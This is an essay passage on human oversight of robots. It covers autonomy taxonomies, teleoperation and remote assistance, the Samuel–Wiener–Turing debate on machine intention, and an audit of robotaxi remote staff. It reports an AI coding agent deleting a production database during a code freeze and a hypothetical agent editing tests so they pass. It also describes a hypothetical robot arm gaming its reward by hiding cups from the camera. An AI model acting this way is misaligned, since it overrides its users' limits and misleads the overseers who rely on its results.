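# Human oversight of robots: whether robots can act without human command, and what meaningful control requires

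## What it means for a robot to act on human command

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, selects actions by computation and carries them out physically. This includes factory arms, robotaxis, drones, robot vacuum cleaners and Mars rovers. People control these machines to very different degrees. A pilot may steer a drone by hand from take-off to landing, while a robot vacuum cleaner can clean a whole floor in an empty house. Human oversight of robots means giving them tasks, watching them, correcting or stopping them, and answering for the results. Engineers, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers all write about it, but they use its main terms differently, especially "autonomy".

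Many people believe that a robot only ever carries out human intentions and would stop without them. This belief sounds plausible partly because it combines several separate claims. An ordinary working robot makes them easier to distinguish.

### One warehouse robot and five claims

Proteus is a flat, wheeled robot that Amazon uses in its warehouses. It drives under a cart of packages, lifts it and carries it towards the trucks. Before any run begins, engineers have written the software and somebody at Amazon has decided that carts should go from the packing area to the trucks. The order for a single trip then comes from warehouse management software that people set up earlier, for instance when a truck is due and a cart has to meet it.

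Nobody steers Proteus during the run. It uses its sensors to find its position on a virtual map, computes its own path, and stops when a person or another robot comes too close. Every two hours or so, it drives to a charging dock and stays about 15 minutes. Amazon still employs "floor monitors" to keep the area clear of dropped objects and spills. Elsewhere, Amazon describes floors where its robots work among storage pods. There, a worker in a special vest walks out to fetch fallen items, and any robot that gets too close to the vest stops.

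Afterwards, technicians take Proteus apart every 13 weeks to clean its cameras, sensors and wheels, run diagnostic tests and replace failed parts. Conor Vance, one of the technicians, compares a robot with dirty lenses to a person without their glasses, and says it could not move at all if nobody replaced its wheels.

Does Proteus, then, work on human command? The question has five parts, and a person could consistently answer yes to some and no to others:

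- People give the robot its goals (the goal claim).
- People start it (the starting claim).
- People must take part while it runs (the participation claim).
- People must keep it powered and repaired (the upkeep claim).
- People ought to stay in charge of it (the authority claim).

The claims about goals, starting, participation and upkeep are factual. People can check them for a given robot, and the answers may change with the next model. The authority claim is a norm about what people should arrange, so observing robots cannot confirm it.

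Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. Vance's evidence about lenses and wheels supports the upkeep claim about as well as anything could, but a robot that needs a technician every 13 weeks may run without human participation in between. A run without human participation is not evidence that the robot chose its own goal. A future machine that needed people for nothing at all would hardly refute the authority claim, since people might then have more reason to insist on staying in charge of it.

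"It would stop without us" also doesn't specify how soon the robot would stop. If the strong form of the participation claim were true of Proteus, the robot would halt as soon as everyone left the room. But it might halt within the hour because of a spill no one mopped up, or keep working until the orders ran out or a wheel broke.

### Two dimensions of autonomy

Amazon calls Proteus its first autonomous mobile robot, but researchers often use the word "autonomous" without explaining it. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 research papers with some form of the word in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of them it was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those it meant that the robot runs without a human operator.

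That usage places robots on a single scale, from much human involvement to none. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that this scale combines two different properties. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, or the degree to which a robot chooses its own actions. Self-sufficiency is a robot's ability to take care of itself, including energy, repair and rescue when it gets stuck. Having one does not imply having the other. Bradshaw and colleagues use "over-trust" for letting a machine direct itself in a situation that exceeds its capabilities, and "under-reliance" for holding back a machine that could cope. Even a machine that is high on both properties can cause trouble, because the people who work with it may no longer understand what it is doing or be able to predict what it will do next.

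Four robots, placed roughly on the two dimensions, look like this:

| Robot | Self-directedness | Self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that an operator steers remotely | Very low: it sits idle without the operator | Low: people steer it, charge it and repair it |
| Early NASA Mars rovers | Low, because NASA chose to direct them closely | High: no one on Mars could recharge or mend them |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | High within its one task | Low: the owner cleans it and replaces parts |
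| Proteus | Middling: software assigns the task, the robot picks the path | Middling: it charges itself, technicians service it |

NASA did not fully use its rovers' capabilities for autonomous action. Because a failure would have been very costly, a sizeable team of engineers managed the rovers in detail, which Bradshaw and colleagues count as under-reliance. The rovers' low position on self-directedness therefore reflects a human decision about risk. The engineers' constant attention does not show that the rovers could do nothing without it.

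Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) point out in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* that a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous because it replaces a person's direction about when and where to vacuum, not because it vacuums, which any vacuum cleaner does. Yet the owner must still clean the filter every week and replace it every two months, according to the care chart in iRobot's *Roomba® s Series*. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that a household robot changes the human role without eliminating it. The person who used to push the machine now sets its goals and checks on its progress.

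All such placements depend on the situation. A home thermostat is highly self-directed and self-sufficient when its task is to keep a living room warm, but it would fail outdoors in Antarctica. For this reason, Bradshaw and colleagues call "autonomous system" a misnomer. They quote with approval a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which says that people supervise all machines "to some degree". That is probably true, but it is a weak claim, because "some degree" covers everything from steering with a joystick to cleaning with a cloth every 13 weeks. The simple view of robots gets much of its persuasiveness from blurring the difference between the two.

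Kim and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, divide the ground more finely. Their taxonomy has six forms of autonomy, sorted by when and how a person or robot is involved:

- Operational autonomy is the degree to which human operators stay out of it while the robot runs.
- Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot itself acts towards a goal that it represents internally.
- Shared autonomy is the degree to which operator and robot are both purposefully involved during the run.
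- Non-deterministic autonomy is the degree to which nobody specified the robot's behaviour before the run. A robot with the instructions "forward one metre, turn left" has little of it, and one with the instruction "get to this point" has more.
- Cognitive autonomy covers reasoning and decision-making.
- Physical autonomy covers freedom of movement and also energy, so a drone that recharges itself has more of it.

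The most useful distinction is between operational autonomy, which means working without an operator, and intentional autonomy, which means pursuing goals. Many earlier scales assume a fixed sum, so that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. Kim and colleagues treat operational and intentional autonomy as independent. A robot that wanders about with no operator and no goal has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy. A drone swarm typically combines a closely involved operator with a great deal of goal-directed activity by the drones. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, adopts the view that more independence for the robot need not mean less control for the person. It also reports that users commonly feel less in control as robots become more autonomous, and cites a grasping experiment in which higher autonomy improved performance while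 users' sense of agency fell. People's sense of control is therefore poor evidence of how much control they have.

Kim and colleagues concede most of the taxonomy's weaknesses. They do not know how to measure non-deterministic autonomy, because a robot's program determines what it does in a given context, however loosely people word the task. They also note the objection that no robot has intentional autonomy, because people made it and gave it its inputs. They reply that a grounded child still has some autonomy. Whether that reply works depends on what makes an intention the robot's own, which is also disputed. None of the six forms of autonomy bears on who should be in charge.

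### Autonomy without self-rule

Roboticists use the word "autonomy" in a modest sense. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, defines it as the capacity to perceive an environment and act in pursuit of objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. A robot can meet this definition no matter who chose its objectives.

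They distinguish autonomy from the wider field of automation largely by the robot's surroundings. A factory welding robot may use feedback to correct its own motion, but engineers have designed the whole workspace with it so that surprises are rare. An autonomous robot has to work in places that nobody has prepared in this way. Amazon uses both kinds. Its Titan robots generally work behind fences and follow lines of floor stickers along paths that a central controller assigns, while Proteus needs neither stickers nor fences. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, instead treat learning as the first step beyond automation, and they class a driverless subway as automatic.

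Outside engineering, autonomy usually means self-rule, as in an autonomous region. The word comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). *Autonomy*, a teaching page from Robotics Through Science Fiction, distinguishes "computational" autonomy, the capability to perform a task independently, from "political" autonomy, the refusal to have a boss. Its example of computational autonomy is the fly-ball governor on a steam engine. Two weighted balls spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. The governor regulated engines without human intervention, but it had no political autonomy.

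Immanuel Kant's version of self-rule is even more demanding, since it requires a will to give itself its own law. Kim and colleagues remark that no current system could have any autonomy by that standard. Pianca and Santucci say that people have so far always supplied a robot's final goals. They add that researchers can make such a goal very general, such as "be curious", and let the robot find and set its own tasks to pursue it.

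"Proteus is autonomous" and "Proteus moves carts because Amazon wants carts moved" can both be true. The engineer who says the first is talking about whether people take part during the run, and the sceptic who says the second is talking about where the goal came from. In a fair number of arguments about robots, the two sides seem to be addressing these different questions without noticing.

### Command, control and the person at a distance

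A person commands a robot by setting its goal and limits, possibly long before it acts. Control is the power to shape, correct or stop what the robot does while it acts. Baker and colleagues describe command as a one-way relation in which a superior can override a subordinate's goals or tasks. They use "control" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean the machinery that carries out an action once autonomy has determined what to do. In one such control loop, a sensor registers a drop in current from a spacecraft's solar panel, and the controller turns the panel until the current recovers, without human involvement.

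A passenger in a self-driving car can command the journey without controlling the vehicle. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for self-driving vehicles, defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything that operating a vehicle in traffic requires from moment to moment, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. The definition excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination. Under the same rules, a passenger may summon the car and enter a destination but neither drives nor monitors the car.

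Teleoperation is one of three common arrangements when the person is not with the robot. The person steers the robot's movements directly, as California's "remote driver" does by braking, steering and accelerating in real time.

In remote assistance, the robot controls its own movement while a distant person responds to its requests or offers advice. In California, a "remote assistant" may give a vehicle information or revised goals when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but may not drive it. Waymo is the largest American robotaxi company, and its *Advice, not control* (2026) says that staff respond when a car sends a request rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the driving software can use or reject their advice.

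The distinction between advising a vehicle and driving it is less clear in practice than in the definitions. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), one Waymo group in the United States, the Event Response Team, could move a stopped vehicle, which looks more like driving than advising. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven operators in 2026, reports that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal accident investigation involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

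Supervisory control is the older and broader idea. A person sets goals, watches and occasionally intervenes, while a computer runs the moment-to-moment control loop. For example, to have an arm on the seabed take a nut off a bolt, the operator enters the steps once: grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull gently. If the arm meets resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the operator also programs the arm to repeat the turn in that case. The computer then runs the sequence as often as necessary while the operator watches with a stop button within reach. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists six functions of such a supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Only some of this work happens during the run, so an operator who seems idle while the arm turns may have done most of it the day before.

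### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes a person's role in a robot's decisions. A person in the loop must approve each critical action before the robot takes it. A person on the loop can watch and veto but need not approve anything. A person out of the loop can do neither while the robot acts.

*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that put large language models into robots, describes a simple case of the in-the-loop position, in which an experimenter reads and approves each reply the model generates before the robot speaks. The test driver in California's rules is on the loop. This person sits in the driver's seat of a car that is driving itself, monitors the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately. Bradshaw and colleagues give NASA's Remote Agent, software for directing spacecraft on distant planetary missions,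 as an example of the out-of-the-loop position. Signals to Earth and back take so long that waiting for instructions would have hampered the response to an urgent problem. The engineers gave up control over those moments but kept command, since people still set the mission's goals.

The three positions are coarser than the graded scales of automation that engineers also use. None of them guarantees meaningful human control, which depends on whether the robot's conduct responds to human reasons and whether a person can fairly be held responsible for it. A robot's position can also change. According to the Defense Science Board report that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, a mission consists of many changing functions, several of them running at once, each with its own division of work between person and computer. "Human in the loop" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies which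 action the person approves.

On an ordinary street, for example, a Waymo car drives most of the trip with its remote staff out of the loop, because they are not watching and so cannot veto its decisions. When the car sends a request, a person briefly advises it but is still not quite in the loop in the strict sense, because the software can act against the advice.

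## Whether a robot has only the intentions people give it

A stronger form of the claim that people give a robot its goals is that a robot has no intentions except the ones people put into it, so whatever it does, it is carrying out somebody's wishes. The classic statements of this view concern a mechanical calculator and a program that played checkers. Neither was a robot, but a robot also selects its actions by computation, so an argument about what programs can intend applies to robots too.

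### The argument from Lovelace to Samuel

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

In her longest example, the person who prepared the engine's cards needed to know the method but not the answers. She worked out how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each new number depends on the earlier ones. After the first two, the same 25 operation cards would work for every further number.

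Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that challenged the idea more strongly. In 1959 he reported that it could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than he could. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a rough list of features of the game that might matter, but he did not tell it how much each feature counted or whether it was an advantage or a drawback.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, argued in *Science* in May 1960 that such machines were escaping their makers' control. Samuel replied in the same journal in September, in a passage quoted in shortened form in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions"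 derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune*, reports that Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules, and machines that would program other machines or design more powerful ones. But he thought no machine would do any of this until a person had shown it how.

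The argument runs as follows:

1. A machine in working order does only what its program and its inputs make it do.
2. People wrote the program, including any rules by which the machine changes its own behaviour.
3. When a machine derives a new aim by following people's rules, that aim is still those people's intention.
4. The machine has no will of its own from which a different intention could come.
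5. Therefore every intention that a machine seems to have is a human intention.
6. People can always correct or stop a machine that has only human intentions.
7. Therefore machines remain subject to people.

The first five steps are Samuel's reply to Wiener. Step 6 comes from the popular attitude Wiener was attacking, that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. Samuel came close to this view in 1964, when he predicted that people would necessarily stay on top because they are the originators.

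### Wiener on understanding too late

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, mainly challenges step 6. He accepts that people may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does, but argues that this may happen only after the machine has finished. His plainest example is a driver who has full authority over the car but whose reaction to seeing a wall comes after the car has hit it.

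An operator also needs information to stop a machine. Wiener compares an operator who lacks it to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Wiener worries that nobody may recognise the strategic moment until it has passed.

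A machine can harm its owner without having a will of its own. Wiener imagines a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory has no purpose except the one the owner gave it, so the owner would go bankrupt even if Samuel is right that machines have no will. Wiener advises people who cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it has started to be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

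Samuel and Wiener may have been closer on whether machines have a will of their own than their quarrel suggests. In draft comments on a paper Wiener had written around 1952, Samuel (1981) quotes him as saying that the dangers of the machine come from human stupidities and shortcomings, not from "an independent will". Samuel thought this was still true, though he called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession".

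Wiener's evidence was weaker than his argument. He wrote that checkers programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, because they could beat the programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and showed originality even in how they weighted their strategy. But losing a game to a machine is different from losing control of it. Samuel could not foresee the program's moves, but he could end the game whenever he liked. The bottle factory example isn't really about speed either, since six months is long enough for someone to check the warehouse. Wiener did establish that step 6 should be qualified to say that people can correct the machine if they find out in time.

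### Turing's answer to Lovelace

Ten years before that exchange, Turing (1950) had replied to Lovelace directly. He objected to what later readers made of her remark, especially the idea that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, though he did not think she was wrong about the evidence she had. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated hastily or not at all. People who deny that machines can surprise us assume that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

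That reply is an objection only to step 3. A programmer may write every line of a program without having in mind what the lines will do together. If an intention is something a person has in mind, writing the rules is not enough to make every result intended.

But surprising behavior by itself doesn't prove much about whether a robot has intentions of its own. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number. An onlooker couldn't predict the program's answers, but nobody would credit it with purposes.

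Turing's learning machines are a harder case for Samuel's argument. Turing proposed to build a simple "child" machine and educate it. A reward signal would make the events that led to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment signal would make them less likely. Turing also answered the objection that the machine's fixed rules must already describe everything it will ever do. He agreed that some rules stay fixed, but said that learning changes other, more modest rules that hold only for a time, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. He added that the teacher will often know very little about what is happening inside the machine.

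*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) reproduces a remark that arranging a machine's experiences so that they build it into "a previously intended form" would be gross cheating, almost like hiding a man inside. Samuel did not cheat by that standard. He supplied the list of features, but the program found weights that he did not know.

Turing also questioned step 4, which denies that a machine has a will. He asked who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from a seed that teaching planted. If a machine's aims cannot be its own because they come from teaching, it is unclear why a pupil's aims should be the pupil's own. Samuel saw this consequence and thought it absurd enough to refute his opponents. Turing did not find it absurd. He believed that laws of behaviour might govern people completely, and that no amount of observation could rule this out.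 Step 4 therefore depends on a view of the human will that Samuel asserted but did not defend in the passage that survives in quotation.

### From causing to intending

The argument depends most on step 3, which infers that people intended what they caused. This inference is often harmless. When Proteus, the Amazon warehouse robot, steers around an obstacle, nobody at Amazon planned that detour, but it serves a trip that somebody wanted, and that person would presumably approve of it if asked. "Subsidiary intention" is a fair name for this. The term fits less well when the goal is as general as "be curious", because the researchers want the robot to find some tasks but have no particular ones in mind.

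A robot's aim can't be treated as a person's intention when it defeats the intention it was derived from. Wiener's factory owner intended a profit but caused a mountain of bottles. Saying that the owner also intended the bottles, because they followed from the instruction, would imply that people intend everything that follows from their acts and that nobody does anything by accident.

Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not justify the step, because nothing in the factory has malfunctioned. Turing distinguished two kinds of failure. In an "error of functioning", a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design. In an "error of conclusion", a machine without any fault reaches a wrong result, as when it draws a false generalisation from true observations. Learned misbehaviour is usually more like an error of conclusion.

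A machine can produce a result that neither it nor any person intended. In her 2006 article *Computer systems*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson gives the example of a child who steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies. The designer meant such mines to explode under pressure, and soldiers deliberately put this one in the field. Their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off, but none of them intended to kill that child, and clearly the mine didn't either.

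Samuel considers only the programmer's intention or a will inside the machine, but a machine may do something that nobody intended. People don't escape blame just because they didn't intend the harm. Sven Nyholm (2017) observes in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment run by a randomising algorithm can be responsible for harm they could neither predict nor control.

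### Three accounts of artificial agency

Philosophers have since moved the debate from intentions to agency, which is roughly the capacity to act rather than merely have something happen in you. Johnson, Nyholm, and Luciano Floridi with J. Sanders give different accounts of how much agency a machine can have.

Johnson's view is the closest to Samuel's. She starts from a standard philosophical account of action with five conditions. The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act"; the agent does something outwardly; the internal states cause the outward behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers plausibly meet every condition except the first. To show what they lack, she imagines two men who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary, and who each have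 a gun within reach. One forms an "intending" to shoot and the other doesn't. She attributes the difference to human freedom, and says that computers have nothing like it.

Johnson does, however, attribute intentionality to artefacts. Designers make an artefact "poised" to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and it stays poised after they have finished their work. A search engine, for example, turns words into results that its programmers never listed individually. Johnson thinks that designer, artefact and user act together whenever the machine does something. The machine may act far from these people in time and place, but its behaviour still depends on them.

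Johnson considers the argument that learning machines are non-deterministic, and so perhaps free. She replies that people have no way of knowing whether this non-determinism resembles human freedom, but then concludes that computers are not and can never be independent moral agents. That uncertainty seems to support leaving the question open more than it supports her conclusion.

Hakli and Mäkelä reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They observe that whenever a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, roboticists promise to build it. So they grant robots every capacity in advance, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on values, and ask whether such a robot would be responsible for its actions. They argue that it would not necessarily be, because responsibility also depends on how the robot came to have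 its values. They borrow an example from Alfred Mele in which two people have identical minds, but only one is autonomous, because she acquired her values authentically while somebody else manipulated the other into having them. A robot may be in the position of the second person because its values are engineered.

This is a better defence of human priority than Samuel's because it does not need to deny that the machine has a will. Turing's question about teaching also applies to it. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes his values from a tyrannical father and kills for a living, but later rejects the values he was raised with and becomes a peace activist. If a robot could revise its own values as deeply, it is not obvious why its engineered origin should always count against it.

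Nyholm asks what functions a machine can perform and sorts agency into grades:

- Basic agency is the pursuit of a goal in response to the surroundings, like that of a simple robot that finds objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- Principled agency adds rules about how the agent may pursue the goal.
- Supervised and deferential agency adds an authority who can stop the agent or take over.
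- Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism, and to answer it or change course.

He defines all four as operating within limited domains. He thinks it makes sense to attribute fairly sophisticated agency to automated cars and military robots, but as partners in a collaboration that people initiate, supervise and manage. *Instrumental Robots* describes his distinction as the difference between doing things with somebody else and doing them on one's own, and places current AI in the supervised grade on his account.

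Nyholm's view fits how companies behave after a crash. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California in February 2016, Google accepted some responsibility and promised to improve the software's predictions about large vehicles. The view fits less well when there is little supervision. For most of a Waymo trip, the company has the authority to stop the car, but its employees aren't watching it. Roos de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raises another difficulty. Many people may be involved with a machine without obviously collaborating, so a responsibility gap may remain even if the car never acts on its own.

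In a 2004 article on artificial agents, Floridi and Sanders argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At a given level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it responds. It does not need mental states. Samuel's checkers program counts as an agent to an observer who watches only its play, because it adapts, but not to one who reads the code and sees a fixed procedure for adjusting numbers.

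That explains much of the dispute between Samuel and Wiener, since Samuel was describing the procedure and Wiener the play. Johnson accepts that people can describe computers at many levels, but she objects that levels that separate the machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to moral agency. She seems right that a level suited to predicting a robot may be a bad one for judging it. But her objection doesn't rule out using such a level for prediction, and somebody standing next to a robot arm has good reason to care about predicting what it will do.

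### A robot that learns what nobody meant to teach

As Turing defined it, a reward signal strengthens whatever came before it, which may not be what the teacher intended to reward.

In a hypothetical case, engineers want a robot arm to clear cups from a table into a crate. They mount a camera overhead and program a reward for each cup that disappears from the picture. Early in training, the arm moves more or less at random, and one sweep pushes a cup behind a tall box, where the camera cannot see it. The software issues the reward, which makes that sweep a little more likely. After thousands of attempts, the arm hides cups behind the box quickly and reliably, even though every component has worked as designed.

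A robot trained by demonstration can learn habits that its demonstrators didn't realize they were teaching. Suppose people teach a robot to wipe a counter by doing it themselves, and they always push the crumbs to the left because the sink in the training kitchen is on the left. In another kitchen, the robot pushes the crumbs to the left and onto the floor.

Documented incidents with software agents follow the same pattern, although they involved no robots and the causes need not be the same. *Much Ado About Autonomy*, an opinion essay from 2026, recalls that in July 2025 an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. It also mentions a Google agent that deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. *AIs as Modern Genies* describes a hypothetical coding agent that must make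 software pass its tests and edits the tests instead. The paper proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. In his reply to Wiener, Samuel insisted that a machine is not a genie, meaning that it has no magic and no will, but Wiener had brought up genies because they take orders literally in the stories.

Samuel could still argue that the arm carried out the programmer's intention "as specified in advance", because the programmer specified a picture without cups and the arm produced one. But this defense equates an intention with its specification, and the engineers did not want an empty picture for its own sake. Wiener called such a target "a colorful imitation" of the purpose people really desire.

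Johnson discusses a similar case, a program that injects worms into vulnerable computers and learns the most efficient way into each kind. Its designer and user may eventually not know how it works. She thinks this changes nothing, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn" and the people who built and released it engaged in risky behaviour. Applied to the arm, her argument correctly recognises the engineers' part in what it did. But it does little to explain how the arm came to prefer hiding to lifting, which the engineers need to know before they switch it on again.

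For Nyholm, the arm has at least basic agency, and its engineers are the senior partners because they started the training, can halt it and can change the reward. They keep that role as long as somebody looks behind the box. Floridi and Sanders would let an observer call the arm an agent when describing it in terms of cups, movements and rewards. In those terms, an engineer can usefully say "it has learned to hide them" and predict what it will do with a plate, without making any claim about what the arm has in mind. For practical purposes, the I-beam and motor currents would be the wrong things to look at.

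So the engineers caused the hiding and are responsible for the setup, but they did not intend the hiding. The arm pursues something the engineers did not choose, in the thin sense that it adjusts its movements until the cups are out of sight. Step 3 of Samuel's argument therefore fails in this case, even though nothing about the arm is magical.

### A robot that takes its orders from an AI system

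The warehouse software that dispatches Proteus applies rules that people set up, so somebody planned for it to order the robot to fetch a particular cart. This reasoning does not apply when the system giving the orders composes instructions that no one wrote.

*Much Ado About Autonomy* reports that NASA's Perseverance rover has completed its first drive planned entirely by AI. The essay uses the rover to argue that people remain the source of all robot goals. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory still defines the mission, the scientific targets, the criteria for success and the boundaries, and the AI decides only how to get from one point to another. This is consistent with Samuel's view, because he expected machines to program machines, and a route to a target that scientists chose is a clear example of a subsidiary intention.

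Suppose the chain of command is looser. A hotel manager asks an AI assistant to keep the lobby tidy for a wedding. The assistant looks at the camera feed and instructs a delivery robot to take unattended bags to a locked storeroom. One of the bags holds a guest's medicine. The robot did exactly what it was instructed to do, and the assistant's plan looked sensible as a way to tidy the lobby, but the manager would have forbidden it at once.

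Wiener expected trouble wherever people couple "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" and communicate the purpose incompletely. The hotel has two such couplings, one between the manager and the assistant and one between the assistant and the robot. The purpose was lost at the first, before the robot received anything, so a more obedient robot would only have moved the bags more efficiently.

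Johnson foresaw machines that take their input from other machines. She argues that people designed those machines to exchange inputs and put them in place for human purposes. So the hotel, the assistant's developer and the robot's manufacturer are all part of the action. But the three may never have spoken to one another, and de Jong thinks Nyholm's account of collaboration does not cover that situation.

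Nyholm's definition of supervised agency requires "some authority who can stop us" but does not specify that the authority is human, although he assumes that people supervise in the collaborations he describes. If the assistant supervises the robot and nobody supervises the assistant, the manager starts the work but has no further part in it. Perseverance's planners had a larger role than that because they set the targets and boundaries.

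Floridi and Sanders allow an observer to treat the robot, the assistant, or the two together as the agent. Taken together, they are one agent that was asked to tidy up and locked away somebody's medicine. Taken separately, the robot correctly carried out a plan that the assistant had got wrong. An investigator would probably want to treat them separately, though the guest might reasonably not care about the distinction.

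*Much Ado About Autonomy* maintains that only a human can define the goal, and that an agent's activity starts with the prompt, the request a person types. In the hotel, all the activity did start with the manager's request, but that request did not mention bags.

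## How to find out what a robot still needs people for

An outsider can find out whether a robot needs people to get its work done by breaking the work into parts and checking who does each one. This makes the question easier to settle than whose intentions the robot acts on, which people may go on disagreeing about.

### A dependence audit

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the functions that the robot's work requires: setting the goal, starting, perceiving, deciding, moving, recovering from trouble, charging and repair.
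2. Name who or what performs each function.
3. Record how often people step in, and for what.
4. Ask what would happen if the robot lost its human help for a minute, an hour and a week.

The audit starts with functions because an auditor who starts with staff will tend to count only people with "operator" in their job title. Amazon's floor monitors would be easy to leave out because they don't direct Proteus, the warehouse robot, but their work belongs under recovering from trouble. Some people on the list may not work for the robot's owner, such as a police officer who frees a passenger from a stalled robotaxi.

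A count of interventions means little unless it is divided by a measure of use, such as miles, trips or hours of work. The auditor also needs to know what the robot would have done if nobody had stepped in, because someone who approves a plan the robot would have carried out anyway has contributed less than someone who replaces a bad plan.

Each period in the last step tests a different claim. Removing help for a minute tests whether people take part in the run. Over an hour, the robot will likely need rescuing, and over a week it will need upkeep. Proteus could probably work for a week without its technicians, but perhaps not for an hour without the floor monitors.

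A network failure cuts a robot off from the company's computers as well as its remote staff, so a robot that stops when the network fails may have needed a server rather than a person.

### Who does what in a robotaxi

Much of the public evidence about robotaxis comes from an inquiry that Senator Edward Markey opened in February 2026. He sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out what he learned.

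All seven companies described their staff's normal work as remote assistance. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should still be able to pull safely off the freeway.

Waymo's letter to Markey contains enough detail to fill in most of an audit. The last column below is a rough estimate.

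| Function | Who performs it for a Waymo car | When a lack of people would start to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The passenger enters a destination | When the current trip ends |
| Starting | The passenger books the car | When the current trip ends |
| Perceiving | Software, with remote agents answering some questions about the scene or the cabin | Within minutes, if the scene is confusing |
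| Deciding | Software, with agents suggesting some paths that it can refuse | Within minutes, if the scene is confusing |
| Moving | Software | Not during a normal trip |
| Recovering from trouble | Software first, then remote agents, then people at the scene | Within minutes of the trouble |
| Charging | Company depots, where electricians maintain the chargers | Within about a day, if someone has to plug the car in |
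| Repair and cleaning | Mechanics and service specialists | Within days |

If a car lost contact with its remote staff for a minute, the passenger probably wouldn't notice, because the agents don't watch the car. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact can keep driving safely until it finds a suitable place to pull over. After an hour without contact, much of the fleet would probably be parked. A week without any people, including those at the depots, would end the service.

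The "moving" row has one possible exception. If a car is stuck in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, Waymo's Event Response Team could use a tool to prompt it to creep out of the lane at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Tesla gives its staff more power. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, they can change a car's path, move it a short way forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. If everything else has failed, they can drive it, but they can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can drive at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says it allows this because it can get a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to fetch it.

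If Tesla enforces that limit, its staff can't be secretly driving robotaxis through ordinary city traffic. But Tesla did not disclose how often its staff intervene, so an outsider can't tell how rare the last resort is.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or one agent for about 43 cars.

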